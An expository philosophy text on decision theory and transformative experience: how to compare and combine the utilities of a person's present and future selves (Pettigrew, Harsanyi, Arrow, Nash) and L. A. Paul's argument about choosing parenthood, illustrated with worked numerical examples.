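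Pettigrew argues that we can't put a person's earlier and later utilities on one scale by assuming that eating chocolate is worth the same to her at both times, because its utility depends on the life in which she eats it. Suppose she is choosing between police work and conservation, and chocolate adds 2 to whatever her career is worth to her. At present, police work is worth 3 to her and conservation 5, so eating chocolate is worth 5 if she will be a police officer, 7 if she will work in conservation, and something in between while she is undecided. Once she knows she is an officer, that career is worth 10 to her, so eating chocolate is worth 12. She likes chocolate as much as before, but the value of the whole outcome has changed. A full description of any outcome includes her career, and Pettigrew thinks she will value every such outcome differently after the police training.

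That last step is not justified in Aneri's case. Jobs vary in how much self-direction they allow. If training makes her rate the strictest jobs higher and the freest ones lower, we should expect her to rate some job in between the same before and after. That job with chocolate and the same job with vanilla would be two fixed points, so Ross's method would work. The objection is stronger for changes where no intermediate option keeps its value. Pettigrew expects that if he adopted a child, he would value every life that included her more than he does now, and every life without her less.

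Even in that case, some gaps may stay the same. If o and o′ are identical except that Aneri eats chocolate in o and vanilla in o′, then

U₀(o) − U₀(o′) = U₁(o) − U₁(o′)

where U₀ is her present utility function and U₁ is her later one. This fixes the unit, because a point is now worth as much to the officer as to the present Aneri. It leaves the zero open, because we could add any number β to all the officer's utilities without disturbing the equation.

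Sometimes a common unit is enough to compare the options. Suppose Aneri would acquire the officer's values whichever job she took. With equal weights, police work would be worth (3 + 10 + β)/2 = 6.5 + β/2, and conservation work would be worth (5 + 1 + β)/2 = 3 + β/2. Police work leads by 3.5 whatever β is. Fernando's case is similar because the same retired man will exist whether or not he signs up for the donations. Fernando can ignore the zero as long as that man has the same weight either way.

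Aneri can't ignore β, because she will become the officer only if she joins the police. β therefore affects the value of police work, which is 6.5 + β/2, but not the value of conservation work, which is 5. If β is below −3, she should take the conservation job. The gap between two ice creams doesn't show whether β is that low, because β leaves the gap unchanged. A government has the same difficulty when its policies will affect who exists or what people come to value.

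### Matching intervals

Pettigrew's own solution, the matching intervals method, fixes the unit and the zero together. It compares how far a self's opinion of one outcome has moved with the distance between two outcomes as she sees them now. We need two such comparisons:

U₀(o₁) − U₀(o₂) = U₀(o₂) − U₁(o₂)

U₀(o₁′) − U₀(o₂′) = U₀(o₂′) − U₁(o₂′)

Once we choose a scale for U₀, only U₁(o₂) and U₁(o₂′) are unknown, and we can solve for them. Suppose Aneri's present utilities are −4 for being out of work, 3 for police work, 5 for conservation work and 9 for running a nature reserve. She makes two judgments about the officer she would become.

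1. Police work would rise in her estimation by as much as the distance that now separates it from being out of work. That distance is 7, so the officer's utility for police work is 3 + 7 = 10.
2. Conservation work would fall by as much as the distance that now separates it from running a nature reserve. That distance is 4, so the officer's utility for conservation work is 5 − 4 = 1.

These are the figures Pettigrew assumed. We can then work out all the officer's other utilities from her preferences among gambles. If she would be indifferent between a desk job and an even chance of the other two jobs, the desk job has a utility of 5.5 for her. The scale we chose for the present Aneri doesn't matter. If we double her figures, the officer's double too, and police work still scores higher, by 13 to 10.

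She may not need such exact judgments. If r is the rise in her rating of police work and α is her present self's weight, police work is worth 3 + r(1 − α). It beats conservation work, which she now rates 2 points higher, if r is greater than 2/(1 − α). When the weights are equal, she only has to decide whether her rating of police work would rise by more than 4 points, twice the current gap between the jobs. This simple version doesn't need the second comparison, because the calculation doesn't use the rating she would give conservation work as an officer. She would need that comparison if she were unsure how her police career would go, since she would then have to place several outcomes on the officer's scale.

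Pettigrew thinks it is reasonable to expect an agent to make the rough judgment, because she only has to compare differences in how much she wants things, not judge the absolute strength of a desire. But one of these differences is between two selves. To know how far her opinion of police work has risen, she must compare how much she wants it now with how much she wanted it then. Someone who can do that can also recognise when the rise is zero, so the method relies on the same ability as Ross's and makes fuller use of it.

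The timing of Aneri's comparison also matters. Pettigrew describes a later self looking back, and someone who had been an officer for five years might well be able to say that the job had come to matter to her as much as her old dream once did. But Aneri has to decide before she becomes an officer. Pettigrew doubted that she could use Harsanyi's method because she might be unable to imagine her future self's point of view, and the same doubt applies here. She could ask serving officers how much their own opinions changed. Their answers would at least be in a form she could use, since they would refer to familiar things like being out of work. She would have to trust that the officers remembered their old values correctly, and that the difference in value between police work and unemployment was about as large for them as it is for her.

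### Giving every self an equal say

The zero-one rule is one of a family of methods that use only the utility numbers and need no memory or empathy. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) sought the best of these methods. They wrote mainly about moral uncertainty, and they judged each method by whether theories in which a person has equal confidence have equal influence on what she does.

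The zero-one rule fails this test. Suppose someone is 99% confident in a version of utilitarianism whose outcomes range from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying. A murderer at the door asks where her family is. The zero-one rule makes lying to him as bad under the ban as ten billion lives of agony are under utilitarianism. It therefore requires her to tell him the truth, and would do so even if her credence in the ban were 0.000001%. The ban gets far too much influence because it puts nearly every act at one of two extremes.

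Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose instead that every theory's ratings should have the same variance, a measure of how widely they are spread around their average. To achieve this, we divide each theory's ratings by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. They argue, first, that a theory that rated every option the same would have no influence on any decision, so we could measure a theory's influence by how far its ratings are from uniform. If we measure this like the distance between two points in space, it is proportional to the standard deviation. Second, they suppose that the person's credence in one theory increases slightly, and require the resulting improvement in her decisions, as that theory rates them, to be the same for every theory. Only equal variance achieves this. Both arguments depend on choices that could have been made differently. For example, a different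 measure of distance in the first would lead back to the zero-one rule. The researchers draw their conclusion tentatively, and a collaborator who described the project in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* thought that "in a certain sense, this work failed".

Variance has a further problem when the judges are selves, because it fixes the unit of each scale but not the zero. Fixing the unit is enough for moral theories, since each theory judges every option whatever the person does, but it isn't enough for Aneri. We could also set every self's average rating to zero, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention as a convenience. If we consider only the two jobs, the present Aneri's 3 and 5 become −1 and 1, and the officer's 10 and 1 become 1 and −1. With equal weights, police work scores 0 and conservation work scores 1. Setting the averages to zero therefore rules out police work as long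 as her present self has any weight, because neither self can rate a job above 1 and her present self rates police work at −1.

Normalising over every decision a person might face gives less extreme results, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer it. They show that normalising within each decision can lead someone to choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Normalising that way also makes every decision equally important to every theory. They concede that the wider version is much harder to use, but reply that they are describing what makes a choice correct, not giving people a procedure. Pettigrew wants a method that Aneri could use while she decides, and she has little idea how the officer would rate every option she might ever face.

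More fundamentally, it isn't clear that selves should have an equal say at this stage. Suppose a woman cares passionately at twenty about what she does with her life, and at sixty has the same preferences but holds them all a quarter as strongly. She would accept the same gambles at both ages. Equalising the variance would treat the two selves as caring equally about everything. A constructivist can accept that, because she thinks there is no further difference between selves who would accept the same gambles. For a realist, the loss of intensity is itself a change in values, and the method removes it. Pettigrew can already account for fairness through his weights. If the older woman deserves a larger say than her mild preferences would give her, he can increase her weight without treating those preferences as stronger than they are.

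### When the risk is part of the value

All these methods, except perhaps matching intervals, assume that we can first measure each self's own utilities, which we usually do with gambles. In *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, Randell (2023) argues that gambles give the wrong answer for many of the choices that change people most. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she couldn't have known without it and changes what she values.

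Climbing is the clearest example. Mountaineers don't want to fall, but many would say that the danger is part of what makes reaching the summit worthwhile, and that reaching it safely would be a different and lesser thing. Suppose a climber prefers an ascent with a 90% chance of success to one that is certain to succeed. If success is better than failure, no utilities for the two can represent this preference, because 0.9 × U(success) + 0.1 × U(failure) is always less than U(success). The standard method assumes that a chance of something good is valuable only because of what it might bring. H. Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley had already rejected that assumption in 2015, partly because winning a lottery against long odds can please people even when the prize is worth less than the ticket.

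Randell extends the point to less dangerous changes. A new teacher risks becoming like her jaded colleagues, who have stopped believing in their students. She can be proud of having faced that risk and kept her ideals, and her career would have been less of an achievement without it. To measure the value of such a career by gambles, we have to suppose that she is guaranteed to have it. Randell argues that a guaranteed success contains no real risk, so we would be measuring something else. Randell allows that some transformative experiences, such as marrying a partner of many years, involve little risk of this kind.

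The obvious reply is to include the risk in the description of the outcome, so that the climber values "reaching the summit after a dangerous climb". Randell objects that this still guarantees that the climber overcomes the danger, and that it adds risk to the outcome just to save the theory. But a lottery winner knows for certain that she has won, even though the odds were against her. Similarly, we can suppose it certain that a climb ended well without supposing that it was safe. Pettigrew can justifiably use such descriptions because his rule already requires outcomes to include everything that any of the selves cares about.

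Measuring the utility of that dangerous climb is still difficult, because we must offer it as an alternative to a gamble. A person who cares about risk for its own sake may also care about the risk in the gamble, and her answer will then reflect both risks. Randell doubts that Buchak's theory of risk could help, because it keeps a person's attitude to risk separate from the utilities of outcomes. She also considers relying on the testimony of people who have been through the change, whose reports might already include the value of the risk. But they would need a way to put numbers on that value without using gambles, and someone who borrowed their figures might never think about the risks she was about to run.

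Matching intervals suggests another way to build a utility scale. If Aneri can compare a change in her own values with the distance between two jobs, she can presumably compare the distances between several pairs of jobs as she sees them now. With enough of these comparisons, she could build her whole scale without considering any gambles. The climber could likewise judge whether the danger adds more to the summit than good weather would. This method relies entirely on a person's sense of how much more they want one thing than another, with no bets to check it against.

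## Voting, bargaining and averaging as ways to combine values

Even if Aneri could put all her selves' utilities on one scale, she would still have to combine them, and averaging is only one way to do it. The methods are easiest to compare in a case where the same selves exist whatever the person chooses. Hana is about to move permanently to a city, a market town or a remote farm. She loves company now, but she knows she will prefer quiet in ten years, wherever she lives. Her present self rates the city at 10, the town at 5 and the farm at 1. Her later self will rate them at 1, 5 and 8. Suppose at first that both selves have equal weight.

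### Rankings alone

Without a common scale, Hana would have only her selves' rankings to go on. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that groups of people were always in this position, because he saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's. He asked how a group could turn its members' rankings into one overall ranking, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out the conditions he imposed. Applied to selves, they are:

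1. The method works whatever rankings the selves turn out to have.
2. It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. If every self ranks one option above another, so does the overall ranking (Weak Pareto).
4. No self is a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail.
5. Whether one option ranks above another overall depends only on how each self ranks those two (the independence of irrelevant alternatives).

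Arrow proved that when there are more than two options, no method meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails the second. Suppose one of Hana's selves ranks the homes city, town, farm, another town, farm, city, and a third farm, city, town. Two of the three prefer the city to the town, two prefer the town to the farm, and two prefer the farm to the city. Whichever home Hana picks, most of her selves would rather have a different one. If she always follows her present self, she avoids this cycle but fails the fourth condition.

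In 1954 Kenneth May applied Arrow's theorem, which is about societies, to a single person, treating the criteria by which she judges her options as the voters. He used it to explain why people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Susan Hurley later argued that the theorem doesn't apply when the criteria are moral values, because a moral value can rank given options in only one way. A method for weighing such values therefore doesn't have to handle every possible ranking. Selves are more like voters in this respect. Hana may not know what her later self will want, so she needs a method that works whatever it turns out to be.

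But the theorem may not apply to Hana, because her three possible homes differ mainly in how much company they offer. Suppose each self has a favourite amount of company and likes a home less the further it is from that amount. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of such voters never produces a cycle. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, who has as many voters on one side as on the other. If Hana also counted a younger self who liked the town best, the town would win. However, this guarantee holds only while her selves differ along a single dimension, and majority voting lets two selves who hardly care outvote one who cares a great deal.

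Pettigrew responds to the theorem by rejecting the independence condition. If a self ranks three other careers between librarian and police officer, that is a rough sign that she strongly prefers one to the other, and he sees no reason to ignore it. The Borda count uses this information. Each self gives one point to her last choice, two to the next and so on up, and the option with the most points wins. Hana's present self gives the city 3, the town 2 and the farm 1, and her later self gives them 1, 2 and 3. Each home gets 4 points, so the three options tie.

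The usual complaint about the Borda count is that voters can manipulate it. Borda is said to have replied that his scheme was for honest people. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one voter ranks four candidates A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. B wins by 11 points to A's 10. But if the first voter falsely ranks B last, B drops to 9 and A wins.

Pettigrew points out that selves can't cheat in this way, because the method combines the rankings they really have, not the ones they report. The nearest equivalent would be for a self who ranks police work first and a librarian's job second to make herself actually dislike library work, so that police work wins. It isn't obvious that anyone can do that. But Hana's present self could cheat more easily, because she draws up the list of options. She could add a second city that both selves find slightly worse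 than the first, with ratings of 9 and 0.5. The original city would then get 6 points, the town and the farm 5 each, and the second city 4, so adding an option that neither self would choose breaks the tie in her present self's favour.

The more basic fault is that positions in a ranking are a poor guide to the strength of a preference. If Hana's present self rated the city at 1,000 instead of 10, the Borda count would still give a tie. Pettigrew therefore thinks it suitable only when rankings are all we have. As a compromise, each self could grade the options as excellent, good, poor and so on, and we could compare the options' median grades. With an odd number of selves, this method meets versions of all five of Arrow's conditions. But the selves have to mean the same thing by "good", so the method still needs a common scale, though a less demanding one.

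### Counting how strongly each self cares

Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that utilities don't remove the impossibility unless we can compare them between individuals. If we can, several methods become available. Maximin ranks each option by the utility of the self who likes it least, as John Rawls's difference principle judges a society by how its worst-off members fare. The geometric mean multiplies the utilities and, for two selves, takes the square root of the product. John Nash's bargaining solution of 1950 multiplies together the parties' gains over what each would get without an agreement. In the table, both selves would get 0 in that case.

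| | City | Town | Farm | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present self's utility | 10 | 5 | 1 | City |
| Later self's utility | 1 | 5 | 8 | Farm |
| Borda count | 4 | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| Average | 5.5 | 5 | 4.5 | City |
| Maximin | 1 | 5 | 1 | Town |
| Geometric mean | 3.2 | 5 | 2.8 | Town |
| Nash product | 10 | 25 | 8 | Town |

Averaging favors whichever self has more at stake. If Hana chooses the city over the town, her present self gains 5 points and her later self loses 4, so the city wins when both selves have equal weight. As a result, averaging tends to reject compromises. If her present self has weight α, the city scores 1 + 9α, the town scores 5, and the farm scores 8 − 7α. The town is the best choice only if α lies between 3/7 and 4/9, or about 0.43 and 0.44. If both selves rated the town at 4.8 instead of 5, no weights would make it the best choice, even though it is the only home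 that neither self would hate.

Maximin protects each self from a life she would find dreadful, but it can demand absurd sacrifices. It favours a home that both selves rate at 1.1 over the city, so Hana's present self would give up 8.9 points for the other self to gain 0.1. Maximin also cannot give some selves more weight than others. If Hana expected one gloomy year in which she would rate every life very low, that year's self could determine where she lives in all the other years.

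The geometric mean is less extreme. Under it, doubling one self's utility makes up for halving the other's. But ratios of utilities make sense only if the scale has a true zero, and utility scales don't have one. Adding 20 to every figure should make no difference, but the product for the city becomes 30 × 21 = 630 and the product for the town becomes 25 × 25 = 625, so Hana should now choose the city instead.

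Nash's method avoids this problem because it counts gains from a fixed starting point. It also doesn't need a common unit. If we doubled all the later self's figures, every Nash product would double and the town would still win, but the averages would become 6, 7.5 and 8.5 and the farm would win. This is an advantage because it is hard to put two selves on one scale. Not needing a common unit also means that a self who cares intensely has no more influence than one with the same preferences who cares mildly.

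A bigger difficulty is what would happen if Hana's selves failed to agree. They can't negotiate, and without a deal her present self would choose the city, so the starting point should be (10, 1), not (0, 0). Compared with (10, 1), both the town and the farm are worse for her present self. She therefore has no reason to bargain, and the result is the same as under the rule of present values. We could start from (0, 0) to be fairer to the later self, but that fairness would come from our choice of starting point, and we would need a separate argument for it.

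### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for averaging comes from Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). It was about the members of a society, but we can restate its premises for selves:

1. Each self ranks options, including gambles, by their expected utility.
2. The person's overall ranking also follows expected utility.
3. If every self is indifferent between two options, the overall ranking is indifferent too.

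It follows that the overall utility of an option is a weighted sum of the selves' utilities, plus a constant. To see why, suppose that Hana's two selves rate an option at x and y. By the third premise, its overall value can depend only on those two numbers, so we can write it as f(x, y). Now take a gamble with a probability p of that option and otherwise one that the selves rate at x′ and y′. By the other two premises,

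f(px + (1 − p)x′, py + (1 − p)y′) = p f(x, y) + (1 − p) f(x′, y′)

Only functions of the form αx + βy + c satisfy this for every gamble. If we also require the overall ranking to favour an option whenever some self prefers it and no self prefers the alternative, α and β must both be positive. Dropping c and dividing by α + β then gives a weighted average with the same ranking.

This rules out maximin, as a coin toss between the city and the farm shows. Hana's present self would rate the toss at 5.5 and her later self at 4.5. If she applies maximin to those figures, the toss scores 4.5 although the city and the farm each score 1. That violates the second premise, because in expected utility theory a gamble can't be better than its best prize. If she instead applies maximin to each outcome first, the toss also scores 1, but then she would choose a suburb that both selves rate at 4, although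 both would prefer the toss. The geometric mean leads to the same dilemma.

The earlier cases that cast doubt on the Pareto condition involved people with different credences who agreed for opposite reasons. That doubt doesn't arise here, because Hana's selves agree that the coin is fair. Each self's utilities also already reflect her attitude to risk. A supporter of maximin can still say that one self is certain to end up with a life she rates at 1, and that this matters even if both were willing to take the chance. This position is coherent, but it means overruling both selves for their own protection.

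The economist Peter Diamond attacked the second premise in 1967. Suppose that Hana's later self rated the farm at 10, so that each self gave 10 to the option it preferred and 1 to the other. The city, the farm and the coin toss would then all average 5.5. Diamond thought that the toss would be better than either option, because it gives both parties a chance. If so, the overall ranking shouldn't follow expected utility. One reply is that Hana would then have a reason to toss again as soon as the coin landed, since another toss would be better than the result. Diamond's supporters can answer that both selves have had their chance by then.

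Anyone who cares about fairness between people has some reason to care about fairness between the selves in one life, and averaging leaves it out, except so far as the selves themselves value it. Nobody thinks it unfair to suffer at the dentist on Monday for the sake of comfort on Tuesday, but in that case both selves think the visit worthwhile. Hana's later self rates her whole life at 1, even counting the happy years her earlier self spent in the city, so we can't tell her that those years make up for her unhappiness.

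The theorem also leaves the weights open. In a passage quoted in *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, Harsanyi derives equal weights by imagining someone with an equal chance of being in anyone's place. Hana could imagine having an equal chance of being any of her selves, but she will be each of them in turn, and she knows which one she is now. The exercise shows how she would choose if she were impartial, but it doesn't give her a reason to be impartial. The theorem doesn't cover choices like Aneri's either, because it assumes that the same individuals exist whatever happens. In the operation example, averaging went against the wishes of every self because the longer life contained more selves.

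### Staying close to every self

Pettigrew relies instead on what he calls the principle of minimal mutilation. If selves disagree, any combined set of utilities must differ from some of theirs, but it shouldn't differ more than it has to. Suppose Hana adopted the maximin scores of 1, 5 and 1 as her combined utilities. If we treat each set of utilities as a point in space, these scores are 9 units from her present self's utilities and 7 from her later self's. The averages of 5.5, 5 and 4.5 are only about 5.7 from each, so the maximin scores are needlessly far from both.

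In general, unless the combined utilities are a weighted average of the selves' utilities, some alternative is closer to every self. Any change to a weighted average moves it further from at least one self. For example, the geometric means are about 7.1 from Hana's present self and 5.6 from her later self, but an average that gives her present self a weight of 0.4 is closer to both, at 6.8 and 4.6.

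The argument for weighted averaging has three steps. First, combined utilities should not be needlessly far from every self's utilities. Second, distance between utilities should be measured as it is in space. Third, on that measure, only weighted averages meet the first requirement. The third step is a theorem, so the dispute is about the first two. Pettigrew defends the spatial measure with five conditions he adapted from work by Marcello D'Agostino and colleagues.

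1. The distance between two people depends only on the pairs of numbers they give to each option, not on which option each pair belongs to.
2. Adding an option on which they agree changes nothing.
3. For a single option, the distance increases with the gap between their utilities.
4. If two people are equally far from a third on some options and one of them is closer on the rest, she is closer overall.
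5. If two people rank a pair of options the same way and one of them swaps her two utilities, the distance increases, and it increases equally for swaps of equal size.

The first four conditions allow many measures, including one that adds up the gaps. By that measure, the maximin scores are again 9 from Hana's present self and 7 from her later self, or 16 in all. The two selves are also 16 apart, so no other scores can be closer to both. This measure therefore does not rule out the maximin scores or the geometric means, and the case against them depends on the fifth condition, which excludes adding up the gaps. If one person rates two options at 10 and 9 and another rates them at 2 and 1, the gaps add up to 16, and the total stays the same if the first person swaps her ratings.

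Pettigrew includes the fifth condition because the others compare people's values one option at a time and could miss differences in how people order the options. One can reasonably count a reversed order as a further disagreement. But one can also think, without any obvious mistake, that the gaps between people's values for each option already include all their disagreement. Someone who thinks this can accept the principle of minimal mutilation without accepting that we must average.

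Another point in favour of the argument is that it supports expected utility theory. A counterpart of the learner driver who knows that she will pass would rate practising at 8, and one who knows that she will fail would rate it at 0. If the learner averages these ratings, weighted by her credences of 0.8 in passing and 0.2 in failing, she gets 6.4, which is the expected utility of practising.

But the argument also applies to credences, and averaging credences has odd results. Pettigrew describes Adila, who is 80% confident that it will rain in Bristol tomorrow and 20% confident that the Pope is left-handed, and Benicio, whose figures are 40% and 10%. Both think the two matters are unrelated. With equal weights, their joint credence in rain is 60%, but it rises to about 67% if they learn that the Pope is left-handed. Pettigrew defends this on the grounds that Adila was nearer the truth about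 the Pope and has earned more weight, but that is little reason to trust her more about the weather. The urn from earlier is a harder case, because an observer who knows the set-up should reject the credence that both people share. These cases show that closeness isn't always what we want when we combine attitudes. They don't show that we shouldn't average utilities, since what one self values isn't evidence about some further fact.

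Hana's later self may not want this either. She has to live in the home that Hana chooses, and combined utilities only 5.7 units from her own don't help her if they lead to the city. The principle of minimal mutilation is about representing everyone's opinions faithfully, while maximin is about how badly anyone will fare. To get from one to the other, Pettigrew has to assume that it is right to act on a faithful summary of the selves' values.

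Pettigrew's own rule also weakens the argument, because it allows weights to differ between states, and city life and farm life belong to different states. Hana could give all the weight to her later self when she evaluates the city and all of it to her present self when she evaluates the farm. The scores would be 1, 5 and 1, as under maximin, but each would be a weighted average. To rule this out, Pettigrew would have to say that a self's weight can't depend on how badly a life would suit her. He would need a reason, since he already allows weights to depend on what the selves value, for instance by giving less weight to a self whose values are far from all the others'.

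## Can you know what you will come to value?

Hana could compare her three homes because we assumed she knew what she would want in ten years, and how much. Real people have to estimate what their later selves will value, and every rule that counts those selves depends on the estimate. L. A. Paul argues that we cannot rationally make this estimate for some of life's biggest decisions.

Paul's definition of a transformative experience has two parts, and an experience can meet one without the other. A first taste of durian, a pungent Southeast Asian fruit, is only epistemically transformative, because it teaches someone what durian tastes like but doesn't change her values. An experience is personally transformative if it changes someone's core preferences or priorities. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* (2026) gives parenthood as the standard example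 of personal transformation, and Paul thinks having a first child usually transforms a parent in both ways.

### Paul's argument

In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) considers a couple who can have a child and are deciding whether they want one. As parenting guides advise, they try to picture their lives with and without a child. They may have other reasons, such as concern for the environment or the wish for an heir, but they care most about what parenthood would be like for them.

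Paul compares people without children to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned all the physics and neuroscience of colour. When she first sees something red, she still learns what red looks like. Until then, she can't tell whether the sight will delight or terrify her. Similarly, Paul thinks that looking after a nephew doesn't prepare people for parenthood, partly because it doesn't bring the hormonal changes of having a baby.

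Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, set out the argument in steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Some decisions, including whether to have a child, may lead to an experience that is epistemically transformative for the person deciding.
2. She can't know beforehand what such an experience would be like.
3. If she doesn't know what an experience would be like, she can't rationally judge its value for her.
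4. If she can't rationally judge the value of an outcome, she can't rationally choose between options when one of them may lead to it.
5. She therefore can't make these decisions rationally.

The conclusion also applies to a couple who stay childless because they think parenthood wouldn't suit them, since they are relying on a value they don't know. Paul agrees that people can choose rationally with rough estimates, but she thinks that a prospective parent can't make even a rough one, and that the missing value may be large enough to outweigh everything else. A cautious rule, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, doesn't help, because the couple would still need to know how bad each outcome would be.

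Paul is arguing against the realist who wants to reach a decision by consulting her utilities, which is how Pettigrew wants Aneri to use decision theory. Her argument doesn't apply to constructivism, on which utilities only summarise preferences, so the couple don't need to discover their utilities before they can have a preference. It also doesn't apply to a theory that only evaluates choices. Pettigrew imagines someone who takes an umbrella because Mary Poppins would. On such a theory, he has made the right choice if taking it maximises his expected utility, however silly his reasoning.

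Paul sometimes makes a stronger claim. In a talk that circulates with *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her 2014 book, she suggests that the utility of tasting durian is in a sense not defined for someone who has never eaten it. If so, no choice would maximise expected utility, and we couldn't evaluate the decision afterwards. But her examples show only that we can't know the utility. If it were the intensity of the pleasure we would feel, for instance, it could be definite and still unknown to us.

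### Estimating one's own utilities

The third step is the weakest. Dougherty and colleagues point out that most of us don't know what a year of solitary confinement is like, yet we can be confident that we would hate it. Knowing what an experience is like is different from knowing how good it is, since two people can know the taste of sugar equally well and value it differently. The argument also rules out too much. If it were sound, nobody without children could rationally accept a first date, because the date might eventually lead to parenthood.

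Dougherty and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence about the value of an unfamiliar experience. The first is testimony. If thousands of visitors to a funfair have tried a mysterious closet and all of them greatly valued what happened inside, a new visitor has good reason to try it. The second is behaviour. We can tell that a dog bounding along a beach is enjoying itself, although we don't know what it is like to be a dog. The third is resemblance to past experiences. Someone who dislikes anchovies and soy sauce can expect to dislike Vegemite, and a childless kindergarten teacher who loves caring for children has some evidence about how he would find parenthood. Sharadin (2015) similarly argues that reasonable expectations about what an outcome would be like are enough for a rational decision.

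Pettigrew's *Transformative experience and decision theory* explains how to put such evidence into the formula. As in his aggregate utility rule, each state includes the chooser's utilities. The teacher doesn't know what utility being a parent has for him, but he does know that it is 10 in any state specified as having that utility. So he only needs a credence in each state.

Suppose the teacher is deciding whether to adopt, is certain that his application would succeed, and gives remaining childless a utility of 0. The middle column of the table uses invented figures from Pettigrew's manuscript. The last column adds further invented figures for parents who, like him, already loved caring for children. We must also assume that everyone's utilities are on the same scale.

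| Utility of being a parent | Share of all parents | Share of parents like the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 30% |
| 3 | 60% | 60% |
| −12 | 30% | 10% |
| Expected utility of adopting | −0.8 | 3.6 |

If he knows only the figures for all parents, adopting is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8, and he should remain childless. If he is sure that the last column describes him, it is worth 3.6 and he should adopt. Suppose his credence that the last column is the right guide is q, and that otherwise he would go by the figures for all parents. Adopting is then worth

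3.6q − 0.8(1 − q) = 4.4q − 0.8

He should adopt if q is greater than 2/11, or about 0.18.

Paul considered a version of this reply that divides the outcome of trying Vegemite into "it tastes delicious" and "it tastes disgusting". She answered that we still can't give these outcomes a value, because the words don't tell us how intense the taste would be. Pettigrew avoids this problem by putting numbers into the states, but the teacher has to get those numbers from what parents tell him, and parents will mostly use words like "delicious".

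Dougherty and colleagues accept that the evidence may be too thin or too confused to support exact credences. They borrow a case from Adam Elga in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and we have to estimate the chance that the next item is toothpaste. Perhaps the evidence justifies only a range of credences. If the teacher's range for q runs from 0.1 to 0.6, it doesn't settle whether he should adopt. But people have the same trouble with entirely familiar outcomes, so the problem isn't specific to transformative experience. Mary's case seems worse than it is because she doesn't know whether red will frighten or please her, but this is ordinary uncertainty about which of several things will happen, which decision theory is designed to handle.

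Testimony is less useful when an experience also changes what people value. In *Becoming a Vampire*, Paul asks you to imagine that all your friends have become vampires and love it. She thinks relying on their word alone would be suspect, because they now have the preferences of vampires. Pettigrew's aggregate utility rule uses the utility your later self would assign to her life, and their testimony is the right evidence for that, since she would be a vampire too. But the rule also uses the utility you assign to that life now, and vampires can't tell you how someone with human values should rate it. Similarly, parents can tell the teacher how he may feel about his life in ten years, but to find out how much he values such a life now, he has to rely more on his own reactions to the parts of it he already knows. Whether his later approval should count in favour of adopting is a separate question.

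### Statistics and authenticity

Paul's main objection to such calculations is that they take the decision away from the person making it. Many of the studies reviewed in her 2015 paper found that parents with children at home were less satisfied with their lives, on average, than people without children. Parents whose children had left home were about as satisfied as people who had never had any. The psychological results were more mixed, and a 2013 study found that fathers, though not mothers, were more satisfied than people without children. Someone who chose by the balance of this evidence alone would have to stay childless, whatever she felt about it. Paul imagines two such decisions, both of which she finds bizarre. Sally has always thought that a child would make her happy, but decides against having one because of the averages. Anne has always expected to be a miserable parent, but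 would have a child if the averages were reversed.

In her book, Paul allows that testimony and science give us information, but she thinks this information is incomplete and that we have to weigh it from our own point of view. On her view, someone who sets that point of view aside becomes alienated from her choice. This worry comes from existentialism, and Paul compares such a person to someone who obeys a moral code or a social group whose values she doesn't share.

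Pettigrew replies that the comparison fails because the two people consult others for different purposes. Suppose he reads a survey in which 70% of parents gave parenthood a high utility and 30% a low one, and he sets his credences to match. If he then learned that the respondents' values differed drastically from his in every other area of life, he would abandon those credences, because he wanted to learn about himself and these people would be a poor guide. Someone who just defers to a group has no such reason to stop. Dougherty and colleagues add that "first-personal" can mean two things. Anne doesn't imagine what parenthood would be like for her, but she is still trying to satisfy her own preferences, and they see no reason why authenticity should require more. They think she has just changed her mind about what she would like.

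These replies answer the charge of alienation, but Sally's decision still looks odd. One reason is that it would be a mistake to ignore her lifelong wish for a child, which is evidence that she isn't an average parent, just as the teacher's love of his work is evidence about him. She may also want a child for reasons unrelated to satisfaction. Surveys of life satisfaction don't measure that desire, but her utilities are supposed to include everything she cares about. So Sally doesn't face Paul's choice between ignoring her feelings and being irrational, because she can take both the surveys and her feelings seriously. She may still have to commit to a life she can't picture. That is uncomfortable, and a good reason to spend time with small children first, but it doesn't make other parents' reports less informative.

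### Choosing in order to find out

Paul proposes keeping decision theory but changing what it compares. Someone who has never eaten durian can't choose it for its taste, but she can choose it because she wants to discover what it tastes like. The value of the discovery doesn't depend on whether the taste is pleasant. Paul suggests that people deciding whether to have a child should likewise ask whether they want to discover who they would become.

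As a general method, this ignores too much, though it is a sensible way to order breakfast, where a bad choice does little harm. Pettigrew points out that choosing whether to discover what parenthood is like has the same outcomes as choosing whether to become a parent. Paul has changed only which features of those outcomes count. The couple don't know what the experience would be like, but they may know a good deal about the money, their careers and what they could offer a child. Paul's method ignores all of this, and Pettigrew sees no more reason to consider only the value of discovery than to consider only moral value. In *Choosing to be changed*, McQueen (2017) likewise objects that someone who chose only for the sake of discovery would overlook both her sense of who she is and her moral reasons.

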